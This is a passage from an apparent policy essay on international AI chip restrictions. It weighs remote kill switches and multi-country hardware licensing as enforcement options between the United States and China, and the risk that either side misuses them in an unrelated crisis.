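Chip restrictions are thus better suited to third countries than to a dispute between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues mention some options for such a dispute but leave them out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Governments could also require new chips to run only while several countries keep renewing the chips' hardware licences (described earlier). An offender would then lose its chips without a military attack. But either government could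 use the same switch in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, so both have a strong reason not to install it.
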